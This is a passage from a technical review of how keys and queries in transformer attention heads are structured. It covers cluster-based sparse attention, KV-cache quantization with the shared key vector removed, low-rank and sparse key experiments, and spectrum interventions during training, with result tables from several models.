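A head can also narrow down which tokens it attends to by comparing the query with groups of keys. In *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026) scale each pre-RoPE key to length 1 and cluster a prompt's keys by direction. The clusters average 2,048 tokens, which can come from anywhere in the text. Their method compares each query with the centre of every cluster and selects the best-matching clusters, with a small penalty for large ones, until it has about one sixteenth of the tokens. The model then computes attention over those tokens with their original keys and values.

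For a prompt of about 524,000 tokens, choosing clusters takes only 256 comparisons per query. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, in which 8 of the 32 layers use full attention. At this length, the model averaged 81.8% on five difficult RULER tasks, compared with 82.8% when it attended to every token, and it processed the prompt 2.3 to 2.4 times as fast. At a million tokens, the method lowered the average more, from 63.2% to 55.2%, mostly on tasks with many similar items.

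Grouping by similarity matters for these results. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried grouping consecutive tokens into blocks, representing each block by its mean key and keeping the number of tokens per query the same. In one of the tasks with many similar items, this lowered accuracy by at least 25 points for every block size they tested. Neighbouring tokens often have little in common, so their mean key describes none of them well.

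The clusters must also fit the prompt. The next table shows accuracy at the same length for two tasks with many similar items and for HotpotQA, which asks ordinary questions about documents.

| Source of the cluster centres | Similar items, task 1 | Similar items, task 2 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full attention) | 99.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| The prompt itself | 95.0 | 92.7 | 57.0 |
| The first 64K tokens of the prompt | 95.0 | 95.0 | 56.0 |
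| A general text corpus | 12.0 | 1.0 | 51.0 |

Cluster centres from general text work reasonably well for ordinary questions but fail when the prompt consists of near-identical records. These records probably fall into only a few of the general clusters, so choosing a cluster does not separate them. Centres from other RULER prompts restored most of the accuracy, with 90% and 91% on the two tasks.

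Like Loki, this method supports a claim about finding candidate keys. It computes the final attention weights from complete keys, so its accuracy doesn't show that the weights could be computed from cluster centres alone.

### Why a head chose a token

None of these methods identifies the property of a token that made a head select it. We can't read this property off the directions that contribute most to the score, because the contributions depend on the choice of axes. If the query and the key are both (1, 1), each channel contributes 1 to their dot product. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both vectors are $(\sqrt2, 0)$, and the first channel contributes the entire 2. Since the score is 2 in both cases, we can't use it to determine which description is right.

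Clusters of keys are easier to interpret because their tokens can be inspected. In one cluster from Qwen3.5-4B, the keys closest to the centre belonged to words about habitats, ecosystems and biodiversity from distant parts of the prompt, with cosines of about 0.94 to the centre. The cluster also contained tokens from passages about Arabic numerals and croissants, with cosines of about 0.68. Only one token in the cluster may be relevant to a query that selects it, and the environmental theme may be unrelated to why it was selected. Testing such an explanation would require changing the keys along the proposed direction and checking whether attention changes as predicted.

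## What happens when the structure is removed or changed

Most of the evidence so far comes from measuring keys in trained models. Changing the keys and recording the result gives stronger evidence, but how much it proves depends on what else changed.

### Taking the shared vector out before rounding

The best-controlled of these experiments is in *CarrierKV*, which compares several ways of preparing keys before rounding them to NVFP4, a four-bit format in which each block of 16 channels shares one scale. Everything else stays the same, including the cached values, which are also stored in four bits. The table shows how much higher perplexity is on 32,000-token passages from books than for the same model with a 16-bit cache.

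| Model | No preparation | Mean subtracted after RoPE | Hadamard rotation | Shared vector removed before RoPE | Removed, then Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.917 | 0.688 | 3.50 | 0.204 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.503 | 0.420 | 1.51 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.451 | 0.564 | 0.363 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.363 | 0.508 | 0.437 | 0.119 | 0.102 |

In the last two columns, the model adds the shared vector's contribution back to every score, so without rounding it would compute exactly the same attention as before. The gains therefore show that storing the shared vector wastes precision, but not whether the model could work without it.

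In Qwen3-4B, most of the remaining increase in perplexity comes from quantizing the values. Perplexity still rises by 0.173 with eight-bit keys and the same four-bit values, so removing the shared vector makes four-bit keys almost as good as eight-bit ones. It also improves retrieval. On seven RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens, the model scores 92.6 with a 16-bit cache, 79.4 with plain four-bit keys, 57.7 after the Hadamard rotation alone, and 91.1 when the method removes the shared vector first.

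Subtracting a mean after RoPE works less well because the shared vector rotates with position. *CarrierKV* takes this mean over up to 512 tokens near the start of the prompt. A rotary pair that takes 8,000 tokens to make a full turn rotates only 23 degrees over 512 tokens, so the mean almost equals the shared vector's component in that pair. Around 4,000 tokens later, that component points the opposite way, and subtracting the mean doubles its length. Averaged over a full turn, the subtraction doubles the shared vector's energy in the pair.

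This is consistent with the loss from mean subtraction in Qwen3-4B, which grows from 0.48 over the first 4,000 tokens to 0.85 over the last 4,000. It may also explain why the subtraction does more harm than good in Llama and Gemma. A mean over the whole text would avoid the problem, but it can't be computed until the model has finished generating.

### Why the Hadamard rotation hurts Qwen3

Suppose one channel of a 128-channel head always holds 48, and the other 127 hold normally distributed content with a standard deviation of 1. NVFP4 can store only magnitudes of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 times the block's scale.

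1. Without a rotation, the large channel sets its block's scale to 8. The smallest non-zero magnitude is then 4, so nearly all of the other 15 entries in the block become 0. The remaining seven blocks have scales near 0.3 and keep their content well. The total squared error is about 14.
2. The Hadamard rotation spreads the 48 over all 128 channels, shifting each by about 4.2 up or down. Every block now needs a scale of about 1, and most entries have magnitudes between 3 and 6, where the levels are furthest apart. The total squared error is about 29.
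3. If the method subtracts the 48 first, the error is about 1.4, with or without a rotation.

The rotation flattens the key, reducing its largest entry from 48 to roughly 6. But the small blocks had already confined the damage to one block, and the rotation spreads it to the other seven. *FLAMIA* describes this effect for fine scales. Jokar adds that flattening helps less in four-bit formats with unevenly spaced levels than in those with evenly spaced levels.

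After a Hadamard rotation, the shared vector is larger than the residual in 57% to 72% of blocks in the four models. It makes the rounding steps in those blocks 1.7 to 1.9 times coarser than the residual alone would require, and reduces the content's precision by nearly one bit overall. *CarrierKV* attributes the losses in Qwen3 to its first layers, where the shared vector dominates the keys.

For rotated keys, removing the shared vector improves the ratio of content to rounding noise by 5 to 6 decibels in every model. Yet it reduces the perplexity increase by 3.3 in Qwen3-4B and by only 0.09 in Llama-3.2-3B, so the average loss of precision can't explain the difference. A few badly damaged early layers could account for it, though *CarrierKV* doesn't report a test that repairs only those layers.

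In Llama, rotation alone helps more than removing the shared vector alone, and doing both helps most. Much of the coarse rounding there is probably due to large entries in the key residuals, which remain after the shared vector is subtracted but are spread out by rotation.

#### The same test at three bits

The second comparison uses TurboQuant, which rotates each key, records its length and rounds the result with one codebook. The table gives the perplexity increase with three-bit keys.

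| Model | No preparation | Shared vector removed before RoPE | Mean subtracted after RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.7 | 0.762 | 2.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.1 | 0.329 | 1.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.89 | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.21 | 0.335 | 1.48 |

A three-bit codebook of this kind leaves an error of about 3.5% of the energy it encodes. If the shared vector holds 70% of a key's energy, the error amounts to 12% of the residual's energy. If it holds 95%, as it might in a layer where it dominates, the error amounts to 69%, and most of the residual's content is lost. Removing the shared vector before quantizing reduces the error to 3.5% of the residual's energy in both cases.

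Removing the shared vector brings Llama no gain at three bits, although by this argument it should, because the vector holds at least 61% of the key energy in all four models. At two bits, removal gives the smallest loss of the three treatments in every model, including Llama, but the losses are large, between 1.3 and 12.6. The size of the shared vector is evidently a poor predictor of how much a model gains from removing it.

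### Leaving out part of the positional term

One ablation in *CarrierKV* doesn't restore the nine slowest rotary pairs, which changes what the model computes as well as how it stores the keys. Qwen3-4B's perplexity then rises by 0.456 instead of 0.199.

Without these pairs, distant tokens gain weight relative to near ones. Suppose the distant tokens together hold 20% of the weight, and the pairs had lowered each of their scores by 0.5. Removing the pairs raises the distant tokens' combined share to 29%. The gain is small for each token but spread over thousands of them, and it takes weight away from the relevant nearby tokens.

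This is causal evidence from one model with 4 billion parameters that the trained model depends on a part of its scores that reflects distance and the query but not the content of the keys. It doesn't show that the slow channels became large during training because they produce this effect.

### Overwriting the largest entries

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) disrupted the largest query and key values in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules Are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. Performance collapsed on tasks that depend on the prompt, such as finding a hidden passkey in a long text, solving mathematical word problems and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy fell much less on questions about facts learned in training, such as those about cities or celebrities. Disrupting other values did little harm. The models therefore need these large values to use their context,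 but the experiment can't show what the values do, because disrupting a large channel affects both its constant part and its variation between tokens. The disruption also produces attention scores unlike any that occurred in training. Factual questions may be less affected simply because their prompts are short and the answers are stored in the weights, so they depend less on attention.

### Dropping the weakest directions

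Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SPECTRA*, remove structure from the other end of the spectrum. Their method expresses a layer's keys in directions ordered by energy. In their measurements, a quarter of the directions hold 96% of the key energy. Each direction then receives a number of bits that depends on its variance $v_j$:

$$b_j = \bar b + \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{v_j}{\operatorname{GM}(v)} ,$$

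where $\bar b$ is the average budget and $\operatorname{GM}(v)$ is the geometric mean of the variances. Four directions with variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25 and an average of two bits would receive 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 bits. A direction whose result is zero or less disappears from the cache. The method treats values in the same way but keeps more of their directions.

This transformation concentrates energy, whereas a Hadamard rotation spreads it out. Jokar's survey explains that concentrating energy in a few directions helps when a method can give each direction a different number of bits. Spreading it evenly works better when all channels in a group have the same number of bits and share one scale.

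The next table gives average scores on eight LongBench tasks at several levels of compression. Where the two models' compression levels differ, Llama's is listed first.

| Compression | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| 3.6× | 53.6 | 53.5 |
| 4.6× / 4.9× | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| 6.6× / 6.3× | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| 7.7× | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| 8.8× / 8.9× | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| 11.1× / 11.3× | 48.8 | 48.9 |

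At 7.7×, Mistral has lost two points and Llama has lost none. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to how concentrated each model's cache is. Llama's apparent improvement comes from one task, repository-level code completion, where its score rises from 57.1 to 63.4, while its average over the other seven tasks stays at 52.7. Each task has only 150 examples, and the authors report the best configuration at each level, so differences of a point or less mean little.

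At the highest compression, 11.1×, the losses vary by task. Llama's score on another code completion task falls from 65.7 to 52.8, while its scores on question classification and dialogue summarization fall by less than a point. Code completion often requires copying an exact name from far back in the text, which may depend on small differences between keys.

These results are weak evidence about key directions because the method drops directions and lowers precision together, does both to values as well as keys, and adjusts the output matrix $W_O$ to compensate. One comparison comes closer to separating the effect of dropping directions from that of lowering precision. At equal storage, keeping fewer directions at three or four bits scored much better on Llama than keeping more directions at two bits. It is therefore better to save storage by dropping weak directions than by lowering the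 precision of strong ones. Weak directions can still matter for some tasks, as the BELT results on near-identical items suggested.

### Training with narrower heads

All of these experiments alter a finished model that had no chance to adapt. Training a model with fewer channels from the start avoids this problem. Qwen3-0.6B did much worse when Xie and colleagues trained it with half the query and key channels and full-width values, and they found the same in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Reducing GPT-2's query and key channels per head from 64 to 32 raised perplexity on web text from 17.29 to 20.88 in a version with 124 million parameters, and from 15.03 to 19.89 in one with 350 million.

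Halving a head's width in Qwen3 also halves its number of rotary pairs, so the model has fewer frequencies for telling positions apart. This can't fully explain why the model performs worse, because GPT-2 has no rotary pairs and also performs worse with narrower heads.

Training with 64 channels per head gave a much worse model, even though 64 channels are enough for the directions that hold 90% of the energy in the original model's keys and queries. In the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B, the keys reach 90% with only 50 to 60 of their 128 directions, and the queries with slightly more. The number of directions that hold most of the energy after training is therefore a poor estimate of the width a head needs during training.

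A different low-rank constraint did almost no harm. In multi-head latent attention, a design from the company DeepSeek, a layer compresses its input into one short vector, and each head expands that vector into its own key and value. Qwen3-0.6B reached a perplexity of 4.69 with this design, and the smaller GPT-2 reached 17.38, both close to the standard models. Apparently, the input shared by a layer's heads can be compressed with little harm, provided that each head keeps its full width. Xie and colleagues don't state the length of the vector, so the two constraints can't be compared at equal rank.

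#### Sparse keys

Keeping the head at full width and zeroing all but the largest entries of each query and key also worked much better in GPT-2. With 8 of 64 entries left, the two models reached perplexities of 18.27 and 16.78. Narrowing the head to 32 channels while still keeping 8 entries made perplexity noticeably worse, and widening it beyond 64 helped little. Since the number of non-zero entries was fixed, the benefit of a wider head must come from having more channels to choose from.

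Sparsity didn't hurt retrieval either. After training on ordinary text, the standard Qwen3-0.6B found an item hidden in 4,000 tokens of text 62% of the time, and the version with 16 non-zero entries found it 71% of the time.

Existing models can also learn to use sparse keys, at least up to 8 billion parameters. Zeroing the small entries in a trained model destroyed much of what it had learned, so for mathematics Xie and colleagues first retrained the model on similar problems, with a penalty for changing each head's original attention output. Qwen3-8B then solved 88.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 89.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

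The sparse models might also show whether outlier channels are necessary. Xie and colleagues counted how often each channel was among the 16 that survived in a key of Qwen3-0.6B. They report an average normalized entropy of 0.93, where 1 means that all channels are chosen equally often, and conclude that the model uses its channels almost evenly. But the entropy would also be 0.93 if four channels survived in every key and the other twelve choices were spread evenly over the rest, so this measurement cannot distinguish a head with a few outlier channels from one with none.

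### Controlling the key spectrum during training

In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) ask whether a narrower key spectrum makes attention more selective. They trained 36 small character-level language models, using four random seeds for each combination of three depths and three ways of initializing $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The models have 4 to 8 million parameters and a context length of 128 characters.

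They measured how many directions the queries and keys occupy by the participation ratio, which uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the covariance matrix:

$$\operatorname{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

The ratio equals the number of directions when all have the same variance and approaches 1 when one dominates. Averaging over seeds left 54 combinations of initialization, depth and layer. During training, the ratio rose for queries in 49 of them and fell for keys in 50. With the two independent initializations, layers whose keys narrowed more also tended to develop lower attention entropy, meaning fewer tokens held most of the attention weight. This part of the study is observational, so a third factor could cause both changes.

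Gupta and colleagues tested the direction of causation by altering $W_K$ while training eight-layer models with five seeds. Every 100 steps, they restored the original singular values of $W_K$ in one version. In another, they shrank all but the 32 largest singular values to 5% of their size and then renormalized the matrix. The last column below is the effective rank of the query-key score matrix.

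| Change during training | Validation loss | Attention entropy | Spread of scores | Rank of score matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.207 | 2.19 | 4.43 | 9.7 |
| Restore the spectrum of $W_K$ | 1.216 | 2.29 | 3.59 | 11.1 |
| Shrink the weak directions of $W_K$ | 1.227 | 2.08 | 5.41 | 6.0 |
| Freeze $W_Q$ | 1.220 | 2.55 | 3.59 | 9.4 |
| Freeze $W_K$ | 1.217 | 2.60 | 3.21 | 10.8 |
| Start with $W_Q = W_K$, rotate $W_K$ once | 1.212 | 1.74 | 5.07 | 9.9 |
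| Weakly align $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | 1.215 | 2.18 | 4.68 | 9.5 |

Shrinking the weak directions sharpened attention and restoring the spectrum softened it for every seed, so the intervention on $W_K$ causally affects how concentrated attention is. The lower rank may not be responsible, because the scores also became more spread out, which could explain the sharpening. If all 256 singular values started equal and the renormalization restored the overall norm, the 32 that remained would each grow by a factor of 2.8.

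Scaling up the scores is enough to sharpen a softmax. For example, multiplying the scores 2, 1 and 0 by 1.22, the ratio of 5.41 to 4.43, lowers the entropy of the weights from 0.83 to 0.74 without changing any direction. Freezing $W_Q$ slightly lowered the rank but made attention much softer, the opposite of what we would expect if lower rank sharpened attention. Across the seven averages in the table, entropy correlates at −0.85 with the spread of the scores and only 0.29 with the rank. These results suggest that score size is a more direct cause of sharp attention than rank, though there are only seven averages and one condition starts from a different initialization.

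Forcing the keys into fewer directions also didn't improve the models, and gave the highest validation loss of all, although by only 0.02. The small difference may not mean that the weak directions are dispensable, because the weights could partly recover during the 100 steps between interventions, and predicting a character from at most 127 earlier ones requires little retrieval.

Keys don't narrow during training in all larger models. Gupta and colleagues examined public checkpoints from six models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The key ratio fell over training in the three Pythia models but not in GPT-2 small or the two SmolLM2 models. In GPT-2 small, the gap between queries and keys widened early and later shrank. Low key rank accompanied more selective attention in four of the six models, which is compatible with a causal link but doesn't separate the effect of rank from that of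 score size. A cleaner test would change the rank of the keys while holding the spread of the scores fixed.
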